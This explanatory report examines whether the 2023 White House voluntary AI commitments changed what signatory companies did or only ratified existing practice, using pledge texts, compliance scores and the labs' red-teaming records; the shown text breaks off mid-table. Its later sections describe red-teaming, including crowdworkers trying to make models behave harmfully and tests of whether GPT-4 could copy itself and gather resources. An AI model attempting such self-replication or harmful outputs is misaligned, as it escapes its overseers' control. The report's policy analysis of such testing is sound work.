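# Did the 2023 White House AI commitments change what companies do, or write down what they already did?

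## What did the companies promise in 2023, and what would count as a change?

The voluntary AI commitments are eight promises about testing, security and public trust that companies building generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) made to the White House. President Joe Biden announced them on 21 July 2023 with the first seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The United States had no comprehensive AI law when Biden announced the promises, and his administration presented them as a stopgap while Congress worked on one.

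In this report, "the commitments" means all eight promises, a "pledge" is one of them, and a "signatory" is a company that signed. Nobody disputes that several signatories were already doing some of what they promised. It is unclear how much of what they did afterwards would have happened without the commitments.

### The eight pledges

The July text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In plain words, the companies promised to:

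1. Red-team their models, that is, deliberately try to make them fail or cause harm, with both staff and outside experts doing the trying.
2. Share information about risks and safety practices with one another and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) against hackers and disloyal insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
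5. Give people a way to tell that a picture, video or sound came from AI, by a hidden watermark or by provenance data attached to the file.
6. Publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and which uses suit them.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build advanced AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of the pledges are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company published a report with a new model. But almost any large AI company could say it "prioritizes" research on societal risks, or point to some project in medicine or climate. Any real evidence of change will therefore have to come mostly from the first six pledges.

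Even among those six, the details leave room for a company to comply by continuing what it already does. Each company promised to protect its model weights in line with how it already protects its most valuable trade secrets, so the standard depends on its existing practice. A company can keep the pledge on flaws by adding its AI systems to a bug bounty programme it already runs. The red-teaming pledge is more specific because it lists dangers that testers should attend to: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, help with hacking, the use of tools and control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias. The watermark or provenance data must identify the service or model that made the content, but need not identify the user.

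### Which models the pledges covered

The July text limits any pledge that mentions particular models to generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Those pledges therefore covered no model on the market on the day of the announcement. Four days later, Kahn (2023) noted in *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge than meets the eye* that the pledges did nothing to stop people from using the models they already had to write malware or misinformation.

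This limit applies to five of the eight pledges, those on red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarking and public reports, which cover models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". The other three do not mention particular models, so the limit does not apply to them.

How much the five pledges require depends on the word "current". If it fixes the frontier at July 2023, the pledges cover any later model stronger than GPT-4 and its rivals, so more models come into scope as the industry advances. If the frontier moves with each new release, a company that always stays a step behind the leader could ignore all five pledges without breaking any, because none of its models would be in scope. It is unclear from the text which reading is right.

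The companies that signed in September accepted a different clause. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the pledges cover any generative model stronger overall than the signer's own most advanced one. A company well behind OpenAI was therefore committed to red-teaming and reporting on its next flagship, but not on a smaller model released alongside it. The July clause would have required very little of these companies, since few people expected Salesforce or Adobe to overtake GPT-4.

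The September text is softer in other places. Under it, testers need to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and red-teaming and information sharing must be consistent with privacy laws and contractual obligations. The July text has neither qualification. When the White House announced that Apple had signed, it did not specify which scope Apple had accepted.

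Most of the public saw the pledges in fact sheets, which shortened them and left out the scope clause. In these, the companies promise to test their AI systems before release and to make sure that users know when content comes from AI. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, compared the summary with the detailed text and found that the detailed pledge on AI content covers only sound and images, which leaves out written disinformation. They also found nothing on how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model, or on how a company should decide whether to publish its weights.

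The pledge left a gap on weights, an issue on which the seven companies disagreed. Meta had published the weights of its LLaMA 2 models, while most of the others kept theirs private. When Kahn asked Meta how its practice fitted with the pledge, a spokesperson repeated the company's case for open release. The pledge did not rule out much, since Meta and the companies that kept their weights private could all sign it without changing course.

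### No monitor, no deadline, no baseline

Neither text provides for an inspector, a deadline for companies to report progress, or a penalty. On the day of the announcement, White House officials acknowledged the lack of an enforcement mechanism, according to Diamond's CNN report *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (2023). The law firm WilmerHale reviewed each pledge in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) and found no common set of red-teaming tests and no rule on how often companies must publish reports or how detailed the reports must be. The White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, promised to use "every lever" in the federal government to enforce the commitments, according to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), but the administration had no exact outline of how it would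 do so.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had some power to enforce the commitments, because it can act against companies for deceptive practices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) points out that the commission had previously treated broken public promises as a form of deception. Nonnecke's *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023) adds that testing and reporting would generate documents that the FTC could use as evidence. Signing therefore carried some legal risk. The added risk may not be large, though, because the FTC's interest extends to whatever a company says in public about its operations, so a company that had already advertised its safety testing was exposed before it signed.

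The worst omission for anyone who wants to know whether the pledges caused a change is a baseline record of what each company did before it signed. The text does include an end point, since the companies intended their pledges to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration could have asked each signatory for a page or two on its current practice, but neither text requires this. The baseline therefore has to be reconstructed from the companies' own dated publications, which are uneven and naturally dwell on what each company does well.

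### What people said in July 2023

White House officials conceded at the outset that some companies had already enacted some of the commitments. According to Diamond's report, they said the set as a whole would raise standards across the industry and serve as a "bridge to regulation". Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who managed the policy, expected outside red-teaming to help prepare the way for government oversight. On that view, the pledges could succeed without changing what any company did that year, as long as a law followed.

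Commentators picked up on the concession. Seamans, in *Making Sense of Tech Companies’ AI Commitments to the White House*, argued that all seven companies surely tested their products before release already, and that only the use of outside testers was new. The law firm Slaughter and May made the same point about testing, and doubted that the pledge to publish reports would make companies disclose more than they were comfortable with. Kahn thought the companies were, for the most part, publishing such reports already. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said "Everything will continue on essentially as normal" in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Vows From Big Tech*.

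According to a newsletter article, *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, many established companies already employed independent parties to test for safety and security, so even outside testing was not clearly new. This is consistent with Diamond's description of the commitments as the first time all seven companies had committed to outside testing, since some of them may well have done it before without committing to it. The article classed every pledge except watermarking as relatively easy to fulfil.

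These were informed guesses, because none of the commentators documented what each company was already doing and when it had started. The guesses are still useful for predicting where any change would appear. Seamans would look for it in outside testing, and the newsletter's author in watermarking.

Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at Berkeley, gave two different assessments of the commitments within a week. In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023), she complained that companies wanted to help write the test on which the government would grade them, and the reporter wrote that she did not expect much from the pledges. Six days later, in her own article, she called them a game changer. Both judgements fit her view that the pledges were weak compared with the law the European Union was preparing, but possibly the strongest step that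 American politics allowed. She expected them to have an effect because outside researchers would get access to models and fierce competitors would start telling one another about shared risks.

For *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), MIT Technology Review asked the seven companies that signed in July 2023 what they had done since, and all but Inflection replied with lists of measures. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models reviewed the replies and said it was not clear what the commitments had changed, or whether the companies would have taken these measures anyway. Lists of what the companies did after signing don't show what they would have done without signing.

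### Ratification, additionality and self-selection

A hypothetical example illustrates Bommasani's doubt. A mayor asks the town's ten restaurants to sign a pledge to record their fridge temperatures every day, and six sign. A year later, all six signers keep records, as do two of the four that refused, so the rates are 100 per cent and 50 per cent.

Then somebody finds out that five of the six signers kept records before the mayor called. For those five, the pledge was **ratification**, a formal record of what they already did or had already decided to do. They signed because it required nothing new of them. This is **self-selection**, and it makes signers look better than everyone else whether or not the pledge has any effect. Only the sixth signer changed what it did, so only its records could count as **additionality**, the part of conduct that would not have happened without the pledge.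 Even that is doubtful, because one of the restaurants that refused to sign also began keeping records that year, after a food poisoning story in the local paper frightened the town, and the sixth signer may have started for the same reason. So despite the mayor's fifty-point gap, the pledge changed the conduct of at most one restaurant, and possibly none.

A pledge can also have additionality when nothing seems to change. Suppose that one of the five old record-keepers would have stopped keeping records during a busy summer if it had not signed. Its logbook looks the same before and after signing, but the pledge prevented a lapse. This possibility matters in the AI case because Nonnecke observed that technology companies had been laying off trust and safety staff in the months before July 2023. A pledge that only stopped a decline would be easy to mistake for ratification.

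Self-selection was probably stronger among the AI companies than in the town, since the companies helped word the commitments. Diamond traces the commitments to a back-and-forth that began in May 2023, and Reed said that officials pressed throughout for as robust a text as possible. Tech Brew reported that Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suspected that the vagueness of the result reflected what the companies were willing to accept. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the same university, told NPR that big established firms like such arrangements because they expect the rules to suit them. If Bender and Menaldo are right, we should expect the commitments to describe what the companies already did. But Charles Sauer of the Market Institute told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the government was strong-arming the companies. If he is right, the commitments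 probably led the companies to do some things they would not otherwise have done.

### Four tests

Nobody can run 2023 again without the pledges, so the evidence has to be indirect. Four questions can be put to each practice:

- Did the company do it before it signed?
- Does the company itself credit the pledge?
- Did companies that never signed do the same?
- Did the companies that started behind move more than those in front?

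For the first companies to sign, a company page from before May 2023 shows that the pledge did not start the practice it describes. Talks began that month, so a company that launched something in June may have done so with the coming pledge in mind. Companies that signed later could read the text from 21 July, and White House officials were openly inviting others to join, so anything those companies launched between that date and their own signing may also have anticipated the pledge. A start date after signing proves little by itself, because companies take months to prepare products and policies and a great deal else was going on.

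Credit given to the White House in a press release is weak evidence that the commitments changed a company's practice, because signatories had every reason to present what they were doing as a response to the White House. It pleased the administration and required nothing more of them. The credit counts for more when a company ties a specific change to a specific pledge and can show what its practice was before. A company's explanation is better evidence still when it gives some other reason for a change at a time when thanking the White House would have been convenient.

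Companies that did not sign are the closest thing to a control group. Apple did not sign for the first year, until July 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI never signed. If non-signatories took up a practice at about the same time as signatories, a cause common to both groups is a more likely explanation than the pledge. But a pledge can also work by setting an example. Officials told reporters they expected other companies to see that they too had an obligation to meet these standards. If that happened, the pledges would have changed the conduct of both groups, and the comparison would show no difference.

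The most telling question is whether the laggards changed more than the leaders. If the pledges only recorded what the best companies already did, the leaders would have had little left to change and the laggards no particular reason to catch up. If the pledges changed behaviour, the laggards should have changed most. The leaders here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They scored highest when *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, rated all sixteen signatories on their publicly disclosed behaviour. Because that rating came after the companies signed, it cannot show who was behind in 2023. The evidence for that is what each company had published before it signed. Some catching up would have happened anyway, because a company that starts with nothing can improve by copying its rivals.

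No single answer is decisive. If a company can show that it had a practice before May 2023, and companies that didn't sign had it too, the only reasonable reading is that the pledge wrote down what the company already did. The strongest evidence that the commitments changed what a company does would be a practice that it lacked before signing and adopted afterward, that stayed rare among companies that didn't sign, and that matches the specific wording of a pledge.

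### What else could have caused a change

Several other things were pushing companies in the same direction:

- **January 2023:** China issued rules requiring labels on AI-generated media, which bears on watermarking.
- **May 2023:** Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House.
- **June 2023:** the European Parliament passed its draft of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024.
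- **July 2023:** the FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI.
- **October 2023:** Biden issued an executive order on AI.
- **November 2023:** governments and companies met at Bletchley Park in Britain for the first AI safety summit.
- **May 2024:** the follow-up summit in Seoul produced another set of voluntary company commitments.
- **Throughout 2023:** press and public worried about deepfakes, copyright and the possibility that AI might endanger humanity. Customers may have pressed for safeguards as well, but they tend to do so in private contracts, which makes this pressure hard to date.

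Two of these causes are connected to the pledges. The May meeting was a separate event, but the negotiations began there. The White House said the executive order built on the commitments. If a company started a practice because of the order, the pledges may deserve some indirect credit, and no test of timing can separate the order's effect from theirs.

The prospect of regulation also makes it hard to tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* observed that growing calls for rules gave companies ample incentive to accept voluntary limits while they tried to shape the mandatory ones. A company that expected a law also had a reason to start testing its models more thoroughly, so the signing and the testing would have happened together even if neither had caused the other.

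## Which pledges were kept, by whom, and which were not?

The White House appointed nobody to check on the signatories, so outsiders did. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, adherence was "patchy". In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, was still emailing Amazon about its progress for a planned report on all the signatories. The most thorough check is by Wang and colleagues, who scored all 16 companies on all eight pledges. By their count, the six leading labs had met about three-quarters of what they promised by the end of 2024, and the other ten signatories about two-fifths. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%.

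To get these scores, the authors broke the wording of the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per pledge, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations or has a programme to detect disloyal insiders. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, collected up to 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Where an indicator concerns a particular model, the authors looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3. Two of the authors independently scored all 16 companies and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%, and all four settled the rest by discussion. That is decent agreement, though random scoring would produce about 50%. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's score, so small gaps between companies mean little. A zero means that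 the authors did not find enough evidence that a company met an indicator, which does not show that it broke its promise.

### Red-teaming and bounties against the other pledges

Four other pledges scored higher on average than red-teaming and bug bounties, which people often describe as the most widely kept. Across all 16 companies, red-teaming averages 35% and bounties 34%. The description fits the six leading labs better. By the end of 2024, all six were red-teaming their models with their own staff and had a bounty programme that covered AI. Among the other ten signatories, only Nvidia earned the mark for internal red-teaming, and only Adobe earned the one for adding AI to an existing bounty programme.

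The first column of figures in the table below comes from Wang and colleagues, and the other two come from adding up their individual marks. Model-weight security has two figures because the study scored Palantir in two ways.

| Pledge | All 16 signatories | Six leading labs | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | 43% |
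| Information sharing | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Help with society's problems | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Bounties for reporting flaws | 34% | 75% | 10% |
| Model-weight security | 17% or 23% | 44% | 0% or 10% |

All six leading labs met 13 of the 30 indicators, including those on red-teaming, AI bounties, publishing AI safety research and sharing information with other companies. Red-teaming and AI bounties stand out because they are rare among the other signatories. Anyone who looked only at the leading labs could easily mistake them for common practice among all signatories.

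More than half of the marks behind the 92% for watermarking were given by default. Wang and colleagues gave full marks to eight companies, among them Anthropic, Cohere and IBM, because their flagship models do not produce images or sound and the pledge therefore did not apply to them. The other eight companies average about 84%, which would still put watermarking first among the pledges, though with only eight companies counted. Six of these eight have full marks. Stability AI lost one mark, for sound, and Apple earned none, because it had said that it intended to label AI images in their metadata but had not shown that it was doing so.

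Companies did better on some single indicators than on any whole pledge. All 16 reported what their models can do, and all but Apple published a list of uses that they forbid or advise against. All 16 also belonged to a forum on AI safety standards, through a consortium run by the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues remark that market forces clearly encourage companies to report capabilities, and a company could hardly sell a model without telling customers what it does. A list of forbidden uses protects a company against misuse by its customers, and joining a consortium takes little effort. So the most widely kept parts of the commitments were mostly things that companies had good reason to do anyway.

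No company earned the mark for helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund to teach voters and vulnerable communities about AI, but Wang and colleagues did not count it for OpenAI because it covered what AI can do and left out its limits and impact. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the mark for sharing non-public information with the government. Only Google and Inflection could show that their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product, had real authority.

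The scoring method also partly explains some of the low averages. A company can keep the pledge on flaws with either a new bounty or an old one extended to AI, but Wang and colleagues scored each option as a separate indicator, so a company that kept the pledge could score only 50%. This happened to Google and Meta. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept the pledge, including all the leading labs. That is better than 34%, but the other eight had no bounty that clearly covered their AI.

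The scoring for red-teaming was strict on internal testing and lenient on outside testing. To earn the mark for internal testing, a company had to show that its tests covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but did not earn the mark because it did not say what they covered. Adobe, Apple, IBM and Inflection also described some testing by their own staff without earning it. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI all earned the mark for outside testing by taking part in one public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. If we count any company that describes some red-teaming of its own models, the total rises to at least 13 of 16. Red-teaming was widespread by this looser standard, though the count does not measure how good the testing was.

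### Leading labs and the rest

Wang and colleagues compared the companies by signing date and by membership of the Frontier Model Forum. The July 2023 signatories average 69.0%, the September 2023 signatories average 44.6%, and Apple, the last to sign, has 13.3%. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its six members average 74.4%, and the other ten signatories average 40.7%.

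Comparing companies by signing date is nearly the same as comparing them by Forum membership, since all six Forum members signed in July. Inflection, the only other company to sign in July, never joined the Forum. It scored 36.7%, below the September average, and lowers the July average from 74.4% to 69.0%. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that the kind of company mattered more than when it signed.

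The authors considered whether the July signers did better because they had more time to publish documents. They doubted it, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. The second group signed on 12 September 2023, less than eight weeks after the first, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight weeks seems too short to explain a gap of 24 percentage points. The authors guess that the first group's business practices fitted the pledges better. That would be self-selection, and it would be stronger among the July signers because they had helped to word the commitments.

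The guess is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it. They measure what companies publish, and a company that sells a famous chatbot has more people writing safety documents, and more readers for them, than one that sells business software. The scores would also look the same if the leading labs had responded to the pledges more energetically than the others did.

The scoring rules explain little of the gap between Forum members and non-members. Membership directly earned companies two marks, for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a body that circulates information about risks. Without those two indicators, the gap shrinks only from 34 points to about 30. Default marks narrow the gap, because they raise the scores of the companies that the pledges fitted least. If each company is scored only on indicators that apply to it, the July average falls slightly, to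 about 67%, and the September average falls to about 38%.

Scores also differ among the leading labs. Anthropic earned every available mark for red-teaming, information sharing, bounties and public reporting, but none for the pledge to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. Its courses earned no mark there because they teach people to use its own model, Claude, and the authors wanted training for students and workers in general. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three marks on that pledge. Google is the only company with full marks for research on societal risks, and Meta is the only leading lab with no marks for the security of its model weights. This unevenness fits the authors' guess, since a company that kept following its own priorities would score well on some pledges and badly on others.

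Apple's 13.3% score means less than it seems to, partly because the company had only five months between signing and the cut-off. It earned four marks, for reporting capabilities, joining the consortium, and publishing research on safety and on privacy. Its technical report also describes red-teaming and safety tests, but in too little detail to earn marks.

The record looks better in the companies' own accounts. All seven July signers and Salesforce published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, but Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of these accounts. Meta, for example, counted its public model documentation as information sharing, while the researchers counted only information shared beyond what a company publishes. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty programme without stating that the programme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for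 a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments next to what the company has done about it, but added that the page does not prove that Anthropic met their standard or the government's.

### Model-weight security

The pledge to protect model weights has the lowest average score of the eight. Wang and colleagues split it into three indicators: security controls around the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and a rule limiting access to staff who need the weights for their jobs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two marks each, and Amazon and Google one each. The other 11 companies earned none, by Wang and colleagues' own count.

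The average score is 17% or 22.9%, depending on how Palantir is scored. Palantir mainly sells software that runs on models built by others. In their full score tables, Wang and colleagues gave it all three marks by default because, as far as they knew, it was not a frontier model developer. The companies together have 11 of a possible 48 marks (22.9%) if those three are counted, and 8 (17%) if they are not. In the published edition of the paper, Wang and colleagues give 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, and they leave out the tables that would explain the difference. They state in both places that 11 companies scored zero, which is true only if Palantir is one of them.

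The 17% figure better describes what companies disclosed, because Palantir disclosed nothing about weights. The default was also applied inconsistently. Scale AI's flagship, a defence product called Donovan, is also a system rather than a model, yet Scale AI got three zeros. Leaving both companies out gives 19%. Palantir's marks also raise the group averages slightly. Without them, the September average would be 43.3% instead of 44.6%, and the average for companies outside the Forum would be 39.7% instead of 40.7%, so the rest of the pattern does not depend on them.

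There are at least four possible explanations for so many zeros, and they don't all apply to the same companies.

Some companies may not have done the work. Meta comes closest to a documented case. In a 2023 overview of its safety policies, prepared for the AI safety summit in Britain, it said it intended to put insider threat detection in place, and Wang and colleagues found no later evidence that it had. But a company that keeps its models private is unlikely to have no protection at all, because anyone who copies the weights has the product.

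Others may have done the work without saying so. Only the pledge on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and the authors acknowledge that too much openness about security could weaken it. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce sell insider threat detection or similar security services to customers, but did not state that they used them to protect their own models. Cohere limits access to its cloud infrastructure to authorized employees, and Inflection restricted access to its data and code, but neither mentioned weights, so neither earned the mark. OpenAI scored zero for insider threats, and the source listed beside that score is an article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". Such articles could not earn a company a mark because only its own documents counted.

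The need for secrecy is a poor reason to disclose nothing, though. Anthropic earned its insider threat mark because its safety policy indicates that such a programme exists, and disclosing that would hardly help a thief. For each of the three indicators, at least one company published enough to earn the mark. I think Cohere and Inflection narrowly missed marks because they wrote general security pages for their customers and had no particular reason to mention weights, rather than because they decided to hide something.

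Several more companies scored zero because the pledge suited them poorly. It covers proprietary and unreleased weights, but Meta, Nvidia and Stability AI let people download the weights of the flagship models that Wang and colleagues scored, which leaves nothing to steal. This only partly excuses them, because the pledge still applies before release and to any models they hold back. The pledge fits Palantir and Scale AI even less well, since neither has a model of its own as its flagship. Wang and colleagues list weight security among the promises that made little sense for some signatories, and they recommend that future commitments differ according to a company's role in the industry.

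The last possible explanation is that these measures are a burden. Strict access rules slow down a company's own researchers, an insider-threat programme means watching colleagues, and customers see none of it. Companies could plausibly put this off while readily joining a consortium. But the study did not measure the burden, and it is an odd explanation for companies such as IBM and Salesforce, which already have the relevant products.

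Most of the zeros probably went to companies that the pledge didn't fit or that published nothing relevant. Adobe and Apple are harder to classify. The pledge fits them well, because both train models and keep their flagship models private. The researchers found nothing from Adobe about such protection, and Apple's published security work covers the cloud system that processes its users' requests. Either company might have excellent protection or very little.

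These scores may not reflect current security, because they rest on documents up to December 2024 and leave out anything the leading labs disclosed about weight security in 2025 and 2026. Any later improvement would also have several possible causes, since by January 2025 the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and a presidential executive order had also addressed weight security.

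### Why the scores cannot show change

Wang and colleagues studied whether companies had kept their promises, regardless of when each practice began. A company that promised to test its models kept that promise by testing them, even if it had already been doing so for years. The study looked at companies' records after the pledge, with no earlier measurement for comparison.

The study has no baseline from before 2023, and its search for evidence includes months before the companies made their pledges. To find documents it might have missed, the study asked an AI search tool what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023". Anything that one of the first signers did in the six and a half months before the July announcement therefore counts as keeping a pledge it had not yet made. The search starts more than eight months too early for the September signers and more than 18 months too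 early for Apple.

A few marks rest on even older evidence. Salesforce earned its mark for protecting children through its part in a task force against child sexual abuse material, and the source is a 2019 announcement by Thorn, a non-profit that works on the problem. Two of Meta's marks, for using AI on climate change and for a free deep learning course, rest on pages from 2022. The pledges cannot have started these practices. All three marks fall under the two vaguest pledges, on societal risks and on society's problems, which almost any large company could find some evidence of keeping.

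A document's date can also make a practice look newer than it is. For instance, an Adobe page from 2024 mentions an AI ethics engineering team that the company had created four years earlier. Adobe earned no mark for the team, but some marks that other companies earned could be for practices that began long before the documents describing them. Dating a practice requires finding the company's first announcement of it, which Wang and colleagues had no reason to do for every mark.

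The study also covers only signatories, which excludes xAI and the French company Mistral, so it can't show whether signatories behaved better than companies that promised nothing. Nor does the fact that a company acted after signing prove that it acted because of its pledge. The 15 companies that signed in 2023 joined the consortium after signing, since it dates from 2024, but the government created it, and they may have joined for reasons unrelated to their pledges. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making commitments like these, partly to clarify whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise.

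The zeros are more useful than the marks for judging the effect of the pledges. A company could get a mark for a practice that began before the pledge, or after it for other reasons, but a zero means the pledge had produced no visible change by the end of 2024. The companies received 256 of the 480 marks, at least 35 of them by default for pledges that did not apply. The commitments could therefore have contributed to at most 221 marks, or 46% of the total, and some of those were for practices already under way. Companies may also have made changes they never disclosed, most plausibly in security, which the scores would miss.

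## Were the leading labs already red-teaming their models?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta were all red-teaming AI models before they signed the commitments on 21 July 2023, as their own publications show. There is less evidence from that period for Google, and the earliest evidence that Wang and colleagues cite for Amazon dates from 2024. But red-teaming at these companies ranged from experts on nuclear risk probing a model for months to anonymous workers trying to make a chatbot say something offensive. The companies pledged a fairly specific kind of testing, and only OpenAI was clearly doing all of it already.

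### What the labs had done before they signed

OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4 in August 2022, the month the model finished training. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), the company engaged more than 50 experts in fields including chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. They tested early versions with few safeguards as well as later ones, and OpenAI changed the model between rounds in response to what they found. It also had the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The center's preliminary conclusion was that it probably could not yet do so.

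The risks that OpenAI explored closely match those on the pledge's list. OpenAI's report has headings for weapons, cybersecurity, interactions with other systems, risky emergent behaviour and harms to particular groups. It came out two months before the White House began talks with OpenAI and the other companies, so OpenAI's list may well have been a model for the pledge. For OpenAI, the red-teaming pledge is therefore one of the clearest examples of a commitment that formalised what a company already did.

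Anthropic's early red-teaming was larger but less expert. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers tried to get Anthropic's models to behave badly in conversation. At each turn, a worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and Anthropic used these choices to train its models to be less harmful. The company published the 38,961 recorded attacks for others to study. Roughly 50 workers produced about 80% of them.

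These testers were outsiders, but Anthropic did not choose them for their expertise or know what expertise they had. Ganguli and colleagues contrasted them with the specialists who had tested DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, earlier that year. Crowdworkers can find out whether a model will insult somebody, but they can rarely judge whether its advice on making a pathogen would work. So although Anthropic was red-teaming ten months before it signed, this exercise would not have met the pledge's standard of "independent domain experts". Ganguli and colleagues also called for shared norms and technical standards for red-teaming, so the idea of a common standard was present in the industry well before the White House took it up.

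Microsoft has the oldest claim, having dated its AI Red Team to 2018 in a blog post of August 2023. The company had already signed the commitments by then, so the post is a retrospective account by an interested party. But parts of it would be hard to invent, such as the catalogue of ways to attack machine-learning systems that Microsoft, the research organisation MITRE and others released in October 2020. Much of this early work was about security, such as stopping an attacker from stealing or fooling a model, and Microsoft says the practice later widened to include harmful content. Before Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in early 2023, dozens of its security and responsible-AI staff spent hundreds of hours looking for both kinds of problem. Other staff had already tested the underlying GPT-4 model.

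All the testers Microsoft describes worked for the company. Microsoft presents outside testing as new, saying in the post that it had "recently committed" to independent red-teaming of all its high-risk AI systems before deployment. That fits Seamans's view in July 2023 that outside testers were the new part of the pledge, though they weren't new for OpenAI, which had been using them for a year.

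Meta was also already red-teaming its models. In *Llama 2* (2023), published in the week of the White House announcement, it reported that more than 350 people had tested its new model, including employees, contract workers and people from outside vendors. Some were specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud or civil rights. Testers tried to get the model to help with crimes, give bad medical and financial advice, and violate privacy. Meta ran separate tests on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, which it said had turned up little. Over several rounds, the number of forbidden answers a tester could get per hour from the smallest version of the model fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

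Meta's timing is less clear-cut than OpenAI's. Its testing ran for "several months" up to July, and the talks with the White House began in May, so the later rounds must have overlapped with the talks. Still, the pledge is unlikely to have prompted the testing, because Meta was not among the four companies whose heads met Biden and Harris that May, and an exercise with 350 people takes time to organise. Meta's account of its red-teaming shows little sign of testing for two of the dangers in the pledge, though. It does not mention self-replication, and on models that use tools the company encouraged the research community to do more work.

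For Google, the evidence from before the talks is mostly research. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, its London lab, published a method for using one language model to attack another. Ganguli and colleagues credit the method with exposing offensive remarks about groups of people and leaks of private training data. Google's report on its own AI red team, "Google's AI Red Team: the ethical hackers making AI safer", came out only in July 2023. Some of the team's work must be older, because a company does not build such a team in a few weeks, but the report alone is too late to establish what Google was doing before the talks.

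People outside the companies also attacked several companies' models in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public exercise at the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2023. Wang and colleagues count it as outside testing for Google, Meta and Anthropic. The event took place after the first companies signed, but the plan for it dates from May 2023, so the pledge did not create it. The administration backed the event and announced it as the talks were starting, so it wasn't independent of the White House either.

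Even so, red-teaming was not yet routine by 2023. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), based on interviews with 28 people who deliberately provoke language models, found that formal teams for the purpose "barely existed" at the time of the study. That is consistent with the earlier examples, since OpenAI recruited experts to test particular models and Anthropic used crowdworkers for a research project, but neither effort was a standing department. The pledge could have helped turn such projects into departments, but so could the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) described as the turning point in public concern about AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had both started red-teaming before that release, and Anthropic had published its paper in September.

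### The pledge in three parts

The pledge calls for companies to test models with their own staff, bring in independent experts, and cover every danger on its list. Wang and colleagues scored each part separately, giving credit to all six leading labs for staff testing, four for outside testing, and two for covering all the listed dangers. The last three columns of the table show which labs had earned credit for each part by the end of 2024, next to each lab's earlier record.

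| Lab | Red-teaming before 21 July 2023 | Outsiders involved then | Staff testing | Outside testing | All listed dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, from August 2022 | Experts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Research models, by September 2022 | Crowdworkers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
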